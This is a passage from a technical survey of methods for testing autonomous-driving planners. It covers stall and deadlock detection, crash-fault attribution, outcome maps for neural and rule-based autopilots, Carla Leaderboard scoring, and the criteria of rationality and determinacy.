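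Planning invariants work only where it is clear how the car should behave, so they catch blatant overcaution but are little help in less clear cases, such as a 90 m gap in fast traffic. A computed limit covers these cases but needs a model of how the car brakes and accelerates.

### How long to let a run continue

Whether the ego vehicle counts as stalled also depends on when the simulation stops. At the speed limit of 80 km/h, an arriving vehicle needs 4.1 s to cover 90 m and 14.4 s to cover 320 m. If every run ended after 10 s, a run would be undecided if the arriving vehicle started more than 222 m away and the ego vehicle had not yet moved.

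Even in a run that lasts long enough, a stall can be recorded as caution. The run gets that label once the arriving vehicle has passed first, whether the ego vehicle then sets off at once or stays stopped indefinitely. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to keep the simulation running and time the wait from the moment the road is clear. The time limit has to allow for a slow start. Apollo needs 5.4 s to clear a 24 m junction from rest, so with a 5 s limit for crossing, even an immediate start would count as a stall.

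A timer alone would still misclassify some runs. In a merge with x_f at zero, the ego vehicle is right to wait however long the run lasts, but a timer would label it stalled. For blocking, a short time limit would count a brief hesitation as a failure, while a long one could miss a car that stood across a lane for half a minute before recovering.

### Detecting vehicles that wait for each other

The outcome map is a poor tool for finding deadlocks. It involves only one arriving vehicle, which has priority and never waits if it is scripted to drive at constant speed. In Apollo's merges, both cars sometimes stopped, which would have been a deadlock if neither had then moved.

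Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, built a tool for finding deadlocks among several vehicles that all run the same autopilot. Its oracle works only from their movements:

1. It looks for vehicles that have stayed below a very low speed, such as 0.01 m/s, for 5 s.
2. For each of these, it predicts from the movement just before the stop where the vehicle was heading.
3. It predicts the paths of the other vehicles in the same way. If another vehicle's path overlaps with the stopped vehicle's in both space and time, the oracle records that the stopped vehicle is waiting for the other one.
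4. It draws these relations as arrows between vehicles. If the arrows form a closed loop, it reports a deadlock.

In the simplest case, a car going straight stops for one turning left, which has stopped for the car going straight.

Deadlocks are rare in random traffic, so the tool searches for them. It favours scenarios in which many paths cross and vehicles reach the same place slowly and almost together. For two vehicles at a crossing point, the timing score is |t₁ − t₂| + v₁ + v₂, where t is each vehicle's arrival time and v is its speed there. A lower score suggests that a deadlock is more likely. The score adds seconds to metres per second, so it is useful only for ranking scenarios. If one vehicle arrives 4 s before the other, the tool starts the first 2 s later and the second 2 s earlier where possible. It can also change the routes.

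Cheng and colleagues tested two systems in the Carla simulator, with up to about six vehicles and perfect information about the surroundings. Roach is a driving program trained by reinforcement learning, and OpenCDA is a modular system whose vehicles communicate with each other. The roads were a four-way intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. The team ran each two-hour search five times. They compared STCLocker with random scenarios and with DoppelTest, giving all three the same oracle, and then watched recordings of the reported deadlocks. The table shows the averages summed over the four roads.

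| System | Search method | Reported deadlocks | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

STCLocker clearly finds more deadlocks, but on OpenCDA its lead over DoppelTest falls from 2.3 times as many reported deadlocks to 1.7 times as many confirmed ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude from the reports that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA, but the two driving systems have almost the same number of confirmed deadlocks.

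The oracle's accuracy explains much of the difference. Averaged over the four roads, people confirmed 68% of its reports for Roach but only 40% for OpenCDA. A plain timer that reported any stuck vehicle did worse, at 46% and 20%, so the predicted paths help. The reviewers watched only the runs the oracle flagged, so the figures don't measure how many deadlocks it missed.

Some of the false reports may come from the 5 s window. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that vehicles may start moving again after the oracle has reported a deadlock. A longer window would avoid some of these errors but take more simulation time. STCLocker already takes about 71 s per scenario, compared with 50 s for DoppelTest, largely because it has to monitor stationary vehicles.

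### Do stalls matter as much as crashes?

Song and colleagues presented this work to practitioners at a car manufacturer, who considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority. The practitioners added that the method could become more relevant where many automated vehicles share the road.

Robotaxi fleets already operate that way, and their cars have obstructed traffic. Cheng and colleagues cite two reports from 2024. In April, TechCrunch reported that six Waymo robotaxis had blocked traffic to a freeway on-ramp in San Francisco. The other report describes Waymo cars that appeared to stall and block traffic leaving a music festival.

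An older case shows that a stall can be hard to end. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which traffic cones that were not blocking the road held up a Waymo car for more than 10 minutes. The car called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and a roadside team eventually had to come out. The in-car display showed the surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect that the planner caused the stall.

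These incidents are a good reason to test for stalls, but they provide less evidence about deadlocks. A single car can block a road without circular waiting, and neither team shows that the vehicles in these cases were waiting for each other. The practitioners' ranking is reasonable for a manufacturer whose cars seldom meet each other, but it is harder to defend for a fleet operator, since cars with the same software may hesitate at the same place for the same reason. Stalls can also cause danger directly. Wan and colleagues point to emergency stops on motorway exits and to drivers who must enter the oncoming lane to pass a stationary car.

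### When the car that was hit is at fault

When two vehicles collide, the oracle used by Li and colleagues assigns responsibility to the one whose front end struck the other. This rule works for Apollo's crashes when merging from rest, where Apollo pulled out and drove into the side of a car with priority. But it gives the wrong answer for some of Autoware's merges.

In one of these, Autoware approached the merging point at 10 m/s. The arriving vehicle was 100 m away and the front vehicle 20 m beyond the merging point. Both distances were above their critical values of 91.6 m and 16.9 m, so Autoware could have merged safely by accelerating. It could also have stopped before the main road. Instead, it stopped at the merging point, and the arriving vehicle hit it in the side.

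Under the front-end rule, the arriving vehicle was at fault. That vehicle had priority and needed 60.3 m to stop from the speed limit, so it had to start braking within 1.8 s. Autoware brakes at no more than 5 m/s² and needs at least 2 s to stop from 10 m/s, so it was still moving when the arriving vehicle had to decide whether to brake. Li and colleagues attribute the crash to Autoware's failure to accelerate enough or wait.

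The rule would be most harmful if a tester used it to discard crashes supposedly not the ego vehicle's fault. The arriving vehicle struck the ego vehicle in all 48 crashes on this map, so the tester would discard them all.

Always blaming the ego vehicle would also be wrong. When LGSVL's autopilot merged from rest with the front vehicle 5 m beyond the merging point, it stopped at the edge of the main road, and the arriving vehicle hit it even when it started 320 m away. The ego vehicle had stopped in a bad place, but the arriving vehicle had ample time to avoid it. At the speed limit, the arriving vehicle had about 14 s before the impact and needed less than 6 m to stop.

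A better rule would check whether the arriving vehicle had enough distance to brake to a stop when the ego vehicle first obstructed its path. If the distance was too short, the ego vehicle caused the crash, whichever car's front end made contact. If there was room to stop, the arriving vehicle shares the blame. The oracle already has the necessary positions and speeds, and the braking distances come from the calculation of the critical values.

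## Where defects cluster in autopilots built on neural networks

Engineers can read Apollo's code to see how it decides when to pull out. An end-to-end autopilot learns this from driving examples, and its network contains no readable rule, so testers must find by experiment where it switches from waiting to going. In January 2025, Li and colleagues drew outcome maps for InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. When merging, all four crash mainly near that switching point. They also fail in ways that have little to do with judging a gap, such as turning off the route or running a red light.

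### From sensor data to driving commands

InterFuser and Transfuser combine camera images and laser scans using a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. A recurrent network, which builds its output step by step, then produces the path. InterFuser also has a safety module that accounts for how nearby vehicles might move. LMDrive feeds its sensor data to LLaVA, a language model that also accepts images, and another small network extracts the path. MILE's network outputs steering and acceleration directly, without producing a path first.

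All four autopilots are slow. On an empty motorway, Transfuser reached 4.0 m/s, InterFuser 5.0 m/s, and MILE and LMDrive 6.5 m/s (about 23 km/h). The arriving vehicle runs the same autopilot and is equally slow, so the critical x_a for merges is only about 2 to 7 m. The ego vehicle starts at 4 m/s for lane changes and at 0 or 4 m/s otherwise. Each cell holds five runs.

### InterFuser's merges

The table shows the rows of InterFuser's two merge maps where its behaviour changes. Each row combines the 65 runs from the 13 cells where the front vehicle is at least 40 m beyond the merging point.

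| Ego speed | x_a | Waited | Went safely | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 10.0 m | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 m/s | 11.3 m | 25 | 21 | 19 |
| 0 m/s | 12.5 m | 0 | 64 | 1 |
| 0 m/s | 15.0 m | 0 | 63 | 2 |
| 4 m/s | 4.2 m | 45 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 m/s | 5.0 m | 62 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 m/s | 7.5 m | 1 | 0 | 64 |
| 4 m/s | 10.0 m | 0 | 65 | 0 |

When InterFuser starts from rest, the outcomes at 11.3 m look almost random. Only one of the 13 cells gave the same result in all five runs. With the front vehicle 400 m away, InterFuser merged safely twice, waited once, hit the arriving vehicle once and was hit by it once. A car 400 m ahead should not affect the decision, so these 65 runs are nearly repetitions of one test. InterFuser switches entirely from waiting to going between 10 and 12.5 m, and the arriving vehicle covers that 2.5 m in half a second. Small differences in the sensor data are probably enough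 to change the decision there.

At 4 m/s, the failure is far more regular. When the arriving vehicle starts 7.5 m away, InterFuser merges and leaves it too little room to brake, and 64 of the 65 runs end in a collision. In the few crashes at 4.2 and 5 m, InterFuser moves forward just as the arriving vehicle reaches the merging point, and drives into it.

The calculated critical x_a at this speed is 4.2 m, so in theory InterFuser could have merged safely at 7.5 m. But the calculation treats each car as a point, and the 3.3 m margin is shorter than most cars, so a safe merge may not have been possible. The crashes still count against InterFuser because it started with enough room to stop.

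The map from rest also has isolated crashes, including the one at x_a = 25 m and x_f = 240 m. From 15 m outwards, four of 390 runs crashed, each in a different cell. In all four, the ego vehicle had already merged safely and was stopping behind the front vehicle when the arriving vehicle ran into it. The arriving vehicle was also using InterFuser, so these crashes reveal a defect in how the autopilot follows another car.

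The exact cells where these crashes occurred mean little. If every run had a 1% chance of such a crash, about four of the 78 cells would show one, and the crashes would probably appear in different cells on a second map. A fifth crash of the same kind occurred at 4 m/s. In all five, the front vehicle was at least 240 m away, which may or may not be chance.

### The same band in other merges

The other three autopilots also crash in a narrow range of starting conditions between those where they wait and those where they go. The table compares their merges from rest with Apollo's. The last column gives the time the arriving vehicle would need to reach the merging point at full speed.

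| Autopilot | Arriving vehicle's top speed | Waits up to | Most crashes at | Mostly goes from | Time to merging point at crash distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 5.0 m/s | 10 m | 11.3 m | 12.5 m | 2.3 s |
| MILE | 6.5 m/s | 7.5 m | 10 m | 12.5 m | 1.5 s |
| Transfuser | 4.0 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 2.5 s |
| LMDrive | 6.5 m/s | 20 m | 25–30 m | 35 m | 3.8–4.6 s |
| Apollo | 22.2 m/s | 85 m | 90 m | 95 m | 4.1 s |

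MILE behaves the most predictably, with the same outcome in all five runs of every merge cell. It hit the arriving vehicle in all 65 runs at 10 m with the front vehicle 40 m or more beyond the merging point, and was safe everywhere else on that map. At 4 m/s, its crashes are all at 7.5 m.

Transfuser has a similar band, with 61 crashes in the 65 runs at 10 m, but it also has a column of crashes at x_f = 440 m. From rest, 29 of the 40 runs in that column with x_a between 0 and 30 m ended in a collision, and at 4 m/s, 41 of 45 did. The columns at 400 and 480 m are almost free of crashes outside the band. According to Li and colleagues, these collisions happen after the merge, when one car fails to follow the other safely. If the ego vehicle merged first, the arriving vehicle hit it from behind, and if the ego vehicle had waited, it hit the arriving vehicle.

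The team does not explain why this happens at 440 m. Perhaps the networks fail to recognise something at that spot on the simulated road, such as the parked front vehicle against its background. Moving the whole test to another road would show whether the distance or the location matters.

LMDrive also often drives off the road after merging, usually while approaching the front vehicle. In runs from rest with x_a = 35 m, it no longer crashed into the arriving vehicle, but 18 of 65 runs still ended off the road.

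### Lane changes and crossings

MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive waited instead of changing lanes in every cell of their maps, even with the arriving vehicle 520 m behind. As with Autoware, the map cannot show why, so the team ran extra tests. MILE and LMDrive could not pass a stationary car from any distance between 10 and 100 m. They also failed to change lanes on an empty road when their route required it. These two autopilots therefore waited because they can't carry out the manoeuvre, not because they were cautious about traffic.

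It is less clear whether Transfuser is overcautious. It can change lanes if the stationary car ahead is at least 45 m away, but the test placed that car one braking distance ahead, which at 4 m/s is only 1.9 m. Many human drivers would also hesitate to pull out from so close behind a parked car. InterFuser changed lanes from the same distance, so the test was possible to pass, but Transfuser's apparent overcaution reflects the test set-up as much as its assessment of the traffic.

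InterFuser changed lanes readily, which led to crashes. Most happened when the arriving vehicle started 15 m behind, below the critical value of 19.2 m. But 11 of 75 runs also crashed at 25 m, mainly because the car behind failed to follow safely after the lane change. Every run at 30 m or more was safe.

At yield signs, none of the four ever waited safely. The first three share a simple pattern:

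| Autopilot | Arriving vehicle close to the junction | Middle distances | Safe crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | Crashes and blocking | Both cars in the zone together | Consistently from 30 m, unless x_f is 0 |
| MILE | Crashes, or stops inside the zone | Both cars in the zone together | From 29.1 m starting at rest |
| Transfuser | Crashes and blocking from rest, rule violations at 4 m/s | Both cars in the zone together | Mostly from 30 m, with the front vehicle at least 40 m away |
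| LMDrive | Blocking | Wrong turns, often onto the pavement | Very few |

The critical x_a for these crossings is between about 22 and 29 m. InterFuser, MILE and Transfuser therefore start to cross safely at roughly the same distance as a car that ignored the yield sign would. Such a car would produce nearly the same pattern of safe cells, so the safe cells on these maps are weak evidence that the autopilots judged the gap.

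LMDrive was supposed to go straight at the junction but often turned right, and sometimes the arriving vehicle, which also ran LMDrive, did the same. Starting from rest, LMDrive crossed safely only when the front vehicle stood 2.9 m beyond the junction.

The traffic-light maps are the most misleading, because the standard test begins as the light turns yellow, when a car that ignores traffic lights can still cross in time. In that test, InterFuser crosses safely in every run except when it starts from rest and the front vehicle is within 2.8 m of the junction, and MILE also does well at 4 m/s. But when Li and colleagues tested both with a light that was already red, both drove through it. LMDrive also drove through red, and in the standard test it left the junction too late, blocked it or turned right.

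Transfuser waited in every run. This was correct because at 4 m/s it needs at least 5 s to cross the 20 m zone, plus the time to reach it.

### What separates them from rule-based autopilots

Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of Carla and LGSVL are rule-based, which means that programmers wrote the rules for when the car waits and when it goes. The clearest similarity between this group and the four neural autopilots is the band of crashes in merges. It appears both in a rule-based autopilot with perfect information and in four networks that use sensor data, so neither perception errors nor learning can be its only cause. Pulling out slightly too early is enough to produce it.

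Neural and rule-based autopilots differ mostly in basic driving. No rule-based autopilot left the road in a merge, and three of the four could wait safely at a yield sign. Three of the neural autopilots refused to change lanes, but Autoware was the only rule-based one that did. All four neural autopilots also failed in some cells even though they succeeded in harder ones. The January study reports this for only one rule-based autopilot, Apollo.

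Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two groups have comparable overall failure rates and cannot be told apart by how well they handle critical situations. The maps do not support such a broad conclusion, because a map's failure rate depends on which cells the testers chose, and they chose different ranges and steps for the two groups.

Differences in speed and perception also complicate the comparison with Apollo and Autoware. The neural autopilots faced much slower traffic, which made their test easier, and the team warns that low top speeds can hide design flaws that appear only at higher speeds. But their test was also harder in one way, because their maps include perception errors and those of Apollo and Autoware do not.

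### How the Carla Leaderboard scores a drive

The developers of all four autopilots had already tested them on the much longer drives of the Carla Leaderboard. There, the car follows fixed routes among 100 to 200 vehicles that use Carla's built-in autopilot. At certain points, the software adds a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car running a red light. Li and colleagues repeated these tests on four sets of routes, whose average lengths range from 636 m to 1.6 km, to see whether the scores agree with the maps.

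In version 1.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard, which they used, the score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each incident. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 37.8. The overall score is the average over all routes, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*.

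| Set of routes | InterFuser | MILE | Transfuser | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town05 Long | 57.6 | 10.0 | 49.1 | 27.1 |
| Longest6 | 55.8 | 19.3 | 51.2 | 19.5 |
| NEAT | 79.5 | 65.9 | 76.1 | 41.5 |
| Langauto | 76.9 | 57.0 | 73.7 | 31.3 |

Driving models that behave very differently can get nearly the same score. On Longest6, the scores of MILE and LMDrive differ by only 0.2 points. MILE completed 91% of the distance but had so many incidents that its average penalty factor was 0.21, while LMDrive completed only 24%, with a factor of 0.81.

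Multiplying the penalties also rewards stopping early. A car that finishes a route but hits four evenly spaced vehicles along the way scores 100 × 0.6⁴, or about 13. If it stops halfway, after two crashes, it scores 50 × 0.6², or 18. Participants noticed this and began ending their drives early, so CARLA introduced version 2.1 in March 2025.

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the penalty factor as 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼ·nⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of incidents of type j and cⱼ is the weight of that type. With this formula, the car in the example scores higher if it finishes, whatever the weight of a crash. Scores are generally higher than under version 2.0, and CARLA advises against comparing scores between the two versions.

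### Crashes and defects that the score gets wrong

The penalty for a crash is the same whoever caused it, although other vehicles caused 25 of the 104 crashes in ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues' breakdown of the other 79 casts more doubt on the ranking. Transfuser caused 37 of them and the other three systems caused 14 each, yet Transfuser came second on all four sets of routes. Its problems arose mostly when it was following other cars or changing lanes.

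Crashes involving the added hazards are harder to judge because the pedestrians and cyclists move at a fixed speed and can hit the side of the car. The team considers some of these crashes difficult to avoid. On Longest6, MILE crashed in 55 of 116 tests in which a pedestrian stepped out. InterFuser crashed in four and Transfuser in two, and both completed most of the distance. Those two drive more slowly, which gives them more time to react, but the gap is so large that many of MILE's crashes were probably avoidable.

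The Leaderboard found almost none of the defects at merges. It recorded no merging crashes for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, and no crashes at priority junctions for InterFuser or LMDrive. The maps contain crashes for all four autopilots in both situations. The Leaderboard places its traffic at random, so a car rarely meets another vehicle at just the distance where it would make the wrong choice. Some of its hazards are also of little use for finding defects, such as a damaged road surface that came up 404 times without causing a crash.

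The maps miss some defects. On the Leaderboard, MILE ran up to 1.71 red lights per kilometre and LMDrive up to 2.89. On one set of routes, Transfuser ran 1.54 stop signs per kilometre. The maps include no stop signs, and the red-light failures appeared only in the extra tests. InterFuser's maps also do not show that it often stopped for a red light in the middle of the road, well before the junction, and waited through several changes of the lights until its time ran out. It drove through red when it started close to the junction, so a test from one distance would give the wrong idea of how it responds to traffic lights.

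The two methods give similar results for LMDrive, which left its assigned route on at least half of the drives in every set and at most of the crossings on its maps. Beyond that, their rankings can't really be compared, because the maps don't rank the autopilots. InterFuser could be first on both, since it is the only one of the four that changes lanes. But MILE has the most predictable merges and some of the worst Leaderboard scores, and whether it should rank above Transfuser depends on how much weight a tester gives each situation.

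### Tests of newer planners

The four autopilots on these maps date from 2022 to 2024. Some tests of newer planners also vary the starting situation, but in other ways.

The most thorough study is *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). It tested Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, two neural networks that receive the positions and movements of other road users instead of sensor data, so perception errors don't affect the results. The researchers took driving scenes and changed the movement of one other road user just enough to create a threat, such as a cut-in or sudden braking. They kept a scene only if the car under test could still avoid a crash by reacting after the threat became visible.

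The tests used 100 threatening scenes from each of two collections, nuScenes and CommonRoad, plus the unedited version of each scene. Each learned planner drove every scene four times. A run failed if the planner caused a collision or left the drivable area. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Collection | Planner | Failures in unedited scenes | Failures with the threat | Increase in percentage points |
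|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% (0–1) | 6% (2–10) | 5 (2–10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% (0–5) | 17% (11–24) | 15 (9–21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% (0–7) | 13% (8–20) | 10 (3–18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% (1–8) | 18% (8–28) | 15 (5–25) |

Almost all the additional failures were collisions with the vehicle or person creating the threat. Both planners clearly got worse, but their intervals overlap on CommonRoad, so the study does not establish which one is safer there. Failure rates in the unedited CommonRoad scenes were low partly because the team used Diffusion Planner's plan as the starting point and dropped scenes in which that plan failed.

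The team also raised the difficulty by making the vehicle ahead brake to a stop and requiring a stronger response. On 64 braking scenes from nuScenes, Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 13% to 42%, while Diffusion Planner's rose only from 8% to 11%. On 82 scenes from CommonRoad, Flow Planner's rate rose from 14% to 57% and Diffusion Planner's from 9% to 28%. Half of the harder nuScenes scenes needed braking of only 2 m/s² or less, a third of Apollo's limit.

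These results cover only two levels of difficulty, so they show that failures increase with difficulty but not where they begin. The scenarios also test a different skill from the outcome maps, because the planner mostly has to react to someone else's move instead of deciding when to go. Only 15 of the 100 nuScenes scenes involved a vehicle turning or a person crossing the car's path.

Zeng and colleagues then used such scenes to train Diffusion Planner further. After training on their standard examples, it failed in 34.0% of a set of difficult tests. When the car in the examples also kept a 1.5 s gap to the vehicle ahead, the failure rate fell to 26.7%, but the planner covered less distance in the unedited scenes. Part of the safety gain therefore came from driving more cautiously. An outcome map would be a good way to check whether such training removes a band of crashes or only moves the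 boundary and makes the car wait longer.

Speed matters for newer planners too. In 2026, a student project at Carnegie Mellon University inserted pedestrians into camera images and checked whether the planner RAP would plan to stop in front of them. At 3 m/s it did so in 49% of 144 scenes, although stopping was possible in all of them. At 7.5 m/s the share was 8%, and at 13.1 m/s it was close to zero. Some of the failures at higher speeds may have been unavoidable, and the project judged a single planned path instead of letting the car drive on and plan again. Still, the drop between 3 and 7.5 m/s is a good reason not to apply the maps of the four slow autopilots to normal traffic speeds.

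The students also found that RAP planned to stop in 97% of the scenes at 3 m/s when they gave it input indicating that the car was already braking at 2 m/s². They conclude that RAP detects the pedestrian but has not learned to brake hard, because its training data contain no hard braking.

*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes a way to separate planning from perception in an end-to-end system. UniAD, a driving network with separate outputs for perception, is run with its own planner and then with a conventional one that uses the same perception. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs. The conventional planner completed the route in 31 of those runs, so at least 17% of the crashes were due to UniAD's planner. The cause of the other 151 is unclear because the conventional planner has its own weaknesses, including a tendency to leave the route in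 turns. The planner is harder to swap out in MILE and LMDrive, but a tester could map UniAD once with each planner and compare the crash bands.

*OnCue* (2026) varies how long a hidden pedestrian or vehicle is visible before the paths meet. It reports that IDM-base, a simple planner, hit the pedestrian in all 16 tests with 0.5 s of warning. With vehicles, IDM-base crashed in 60% of tests at 0.5 s (only five tests) and 70% at 1 s (only ten). With 1.5 s or more, it crashed in at most 20%. These results resemble a single row of an outcome map, with warning time in place of distance. LatentDriver, a learned planner, kept a high crash rate in these tests, possibly in part because a road user can become visible before it enters the planner's input.

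None of these studies maps outcomes across a grid of distances to an arriving vehicle and a front vehicle, and no such map appears to have been published for any current learned planner. For merges and crossings, the maps of the four slow autopilots from January 2025 are still the most detailed public evidence of where end-to-end systems fail.

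## When one test result can stand in for others

One of Apollo's outcome maps is unusually tidy. When merging at 10 m/s, the car waits in every cell where the arriving vehicle starts 100 m away or closer, and wherever the front vehicle stands at the merging point itself. Everywhere else it goes safely. Li and colleagues ran 158 simulations to draw this map, but three could have been enough:

- With x_a at 105 m and x_f at 5 m, Apollo goes safely. If it also goes safely in every easier case, this run settles 96 cells.
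- With x_a at 100 m and x_f at 320 m, it waits. If it also waits safely in every harder case, this run settles another 54.
- With x_a at 320 m and x_f at 0 m, it waits again, which settles the last 8.

A tester doesn't know in advance which three cells to pick, but can find them by following the boundary. The tester starts at the smallest x_a and the largest x_f. If the car waits there, it should also wait at every smaller x_f, so the tester moves to the next larger x_a. If it goes safely, it should also go at every larger x_a, so the tester moves to the next smaller x_f. Each run settles the rest of a row or a column, so a map with 13 rows and 13 columns needs at most 25 runs. The uniform 5 m grid for Apollo's merges from rest would need at most 129 runs instead of 4,147, and starting near the critical values would reduce the number further.

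Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if it supports this inference. For a fixed x_e and v_e, the rule for going is:

If the autopilot makes safe progress from (x_a, x_f), it also makes safe progress from any (x_a′, x_f′) where x_a′ ≥ x_a and x_f′ ≥ x_f.

Under a matching rule, an autopilot that waits safely in one case should not fail in a harder one. Apollo breaks this rule when it changes lanes at 15 m/s with the front vehicle 120 m ahead. It waits safely when the arriving vehicle starts 85 to 160 m behind, but its software fails when that vehicle starts 70 to 80 m behind.

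The name comes from a principle in AI research that an agent takes an action if it knows the action will achieve its goal. The rule for going is weaker than this principle, because a planner can satisfy it without ever changing lanes. Autoware did so by waiting in all 381 of its lane-change tests, so it never went safely in a hard case and then failed to go in an easier one.

### Four classes of failure

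In July 2025, Li and colleagues sorted the defects of all eight autopilots into four classes:

- A transition failure is a crash or rule violation around the change from waiting to going. Often the autopilot overestimates its ability to reach the conflict point first.
- An irrational safety failure is a crash or violation in an easier case than one the autopilot has passed.
- Irrational overcaution is waiting in an easier case than one in which the autopilot went safely.
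- An overall failure covers every x_a and x_f for a given starting speed. The autopilot may always wait, always break a safety rule or always leave its route.

In the table, percentages are shares of all test cases. For overall failures, the table gives the number of starting speeds affected.

| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Yield-sign crossing | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | transition 0.8%, overcaution 12.7% | transition 29.4%, irrational safety 3.9% | transition 55.4% | transition 27.9% |
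| Autoware | transition 18.0% | never goes, 4 of 4 | transition 38.8% (corrected) | transition 16.7% |
| Carla | transition 9.0% | transition 17.5%, never goes, 2 of 4 | transition 47.5% | never goes, 2 of 4 |
| LGSVL | transition 31.5% | transition 10.5% | transition 58.1% | never safe, 4 of 4 |
| InterFuser | transition 5.1%, irrational safety 1.7% | transition 12.5%, irrational safety 3.8% | transition 65.5% | transition 6.7% |
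| MILE | transition 9.5% | never goes, 2 of 2 | transition 60.3% | transition 16.0%, irrational safety 7.3% |
| Transfuser | transition 6.8%, irrational safety 4.2% | never goes, 2 of 2 | transition 71.5% | never goes, 2 of 2 |
| LMDrive | transition 2.5%, irrational safety 4.9% | never goes, 2 of 2 | never safe, 2 of 2 | never safe, 2 of 2 |

The 61.2% published as Autoware's failure rate at yield signs is actually its share of safe runs. In the 2024 counts, Autoware waited safely in 63 of 849 tests and went safely in 457, or 520 safe runs in total. The other 329 tests, or 38.8%, contained defects. Correcting the error moves Autoware from the third-highest failure rate to the lowest among the seven autopilots with a percentage for yield signs.

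The entries for LMDrive are also uncertain. For yield signs, the published table lists overall safety failures at both starting speeds, but the accompanying text reports them at only one and describes unintended route changes as a separate problem. The text fits the earlier results better, because LMDrive crossed safely from rest when the front vehicle stood 2.9 m beyond the junction. According to the text, all eight autopilots also had transition failures in at least two traffic situations, but the table lists them in only one for LMDrive. The lane-change entries for MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive count two starting speeds, although Li and colleagues tested lane changes only at 4 m/s.

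### How far to trust the classes

By this classification, five of the eight autopilots are irrational: Apollo and the four neural ones. The boundaries between the classes are loose, however.

The yield-sign percentages for the rule-based autopilots include every defect anywhere on those maps. Apollo had defects in 500 of 903 tests (55.4%). In 337 of those 500, it gave way to the arriving vehicle but broke a rule in the process, for example by waiting inside the junction. The 55.4% is therefore a poor measure of how well Apollo judges when to go.

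Apollo's eight crashes when merging from rest are both transition failures and, by the definition, irrational safety failures. Li and colleagues count them as transition failures, and they do lie next to the boundary. They are also irrational because Apollo crashes in an easier test than one it passes. With the arriving vehicle 90 m away, Apollo merges safely when the front vehicle is 20 m beyond the merging point but crashes when that vehicle is 120 m beyond, which leaves more room ahead.

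Chance complicates the results for the neural autopilots. Suppose every run in two neighbouring cells has a 10% chance of a crash, and the tester runs each cell five times. There is a 24% chance that the easier cell shows at least one crash and the harder one none. The autopilot would then look irrational even though it drives equally well in both. Chance could easily explain InterFuser's isolated crashes.

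For an autopilot that varies between runs, a better requirement is that the probability of failure should not rise as the test gets easier. With five runs per cell, chance is a plausible explanation for a difference between two chosen cells unless at least four runs crash in the easier cell and none crash in the harder one. Transfuser's column of crashes at x_f = 440 m is much stronger evidence because dozens of runs failed there.

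### Restarting a car partway through

Testers would also like a single run to stand in for tests from every position and speed the car passes through. A car braking from 20 m/s passes through 15 m/s and 10 m/s, so a safe stop from 20 m/s ought to make separate tests from those points unnecessary.

Li and colleagues call an autopilot determinate if restarting the ego vehicle partway through a run reproduces the rest of that run. Suppose the surroundings go through the states s₀, …, sₙ and the ego vehicle responds by going through q₀, …, qₙ. If the tester restarts the ego vehicle in one of those states, qᵢ, with the surroundings continuing from sᵢ, a determinate autopilot goes through qᵢ, …, qₙ again.

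A deterministic autopilot always produces the same result from the same start, but it isn't necessarily determinate, because it can still behave differently when restarted halfway. An autopilot that chooses unpredictably between waiting and going can still be determinate, as long as a restart doesn't change how it carries out the manoeuvre it has chosen.

Determinacy fails, for example, when Apollo brakes. Apollo needs 50.0 m to stop from 20 m/s, and it covers the last 20.4 m after slowing to 15 m/s. If the run starts at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 m to stop. With an obstacle 25 m ahead, a car travelling at 15 m/s would therefore stop in time in the first case and crash in the second, although its position and speed are the same in both.

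| Autopilot | Stopping distance at 15 m/s, already braking from 20 m/s | Stopping distance when the run starts at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 20.4 m | 31.7 m |
| Autoware | 23.6 m | 29.8 m |
| Carla | 13.8 m | 15.8 m |

The gap widens at higher speeds. At 27.5 m/s, Apollo needs 26.0 m more braking distance if it has only just begun to brake than if it has been slowing from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference is 22.1 m. LGSVL's autopilot is the only one of the eight whose braking passes this check.

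This happens because Apollo takes time to build up its braking. A car slowing from 20 m/s is already braking at the full 6 m/s² when it reaches 15 m/s. A car that starts at 15 m/s covers 20.3 m before it reaches full braking, which is almost the other car's entire stopping distance.

This problem does not arise when the braking rate b is constant. The stopping distance from speed v is then v²/(2b), and slowing from 20 to 15 m/s takes (20² − 15²)/(2b). With b at 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s and uses 14.6 m of that to slow to 15 m/s. The remaining 18.8 m is exactly the stopping distance from 15 m/s.

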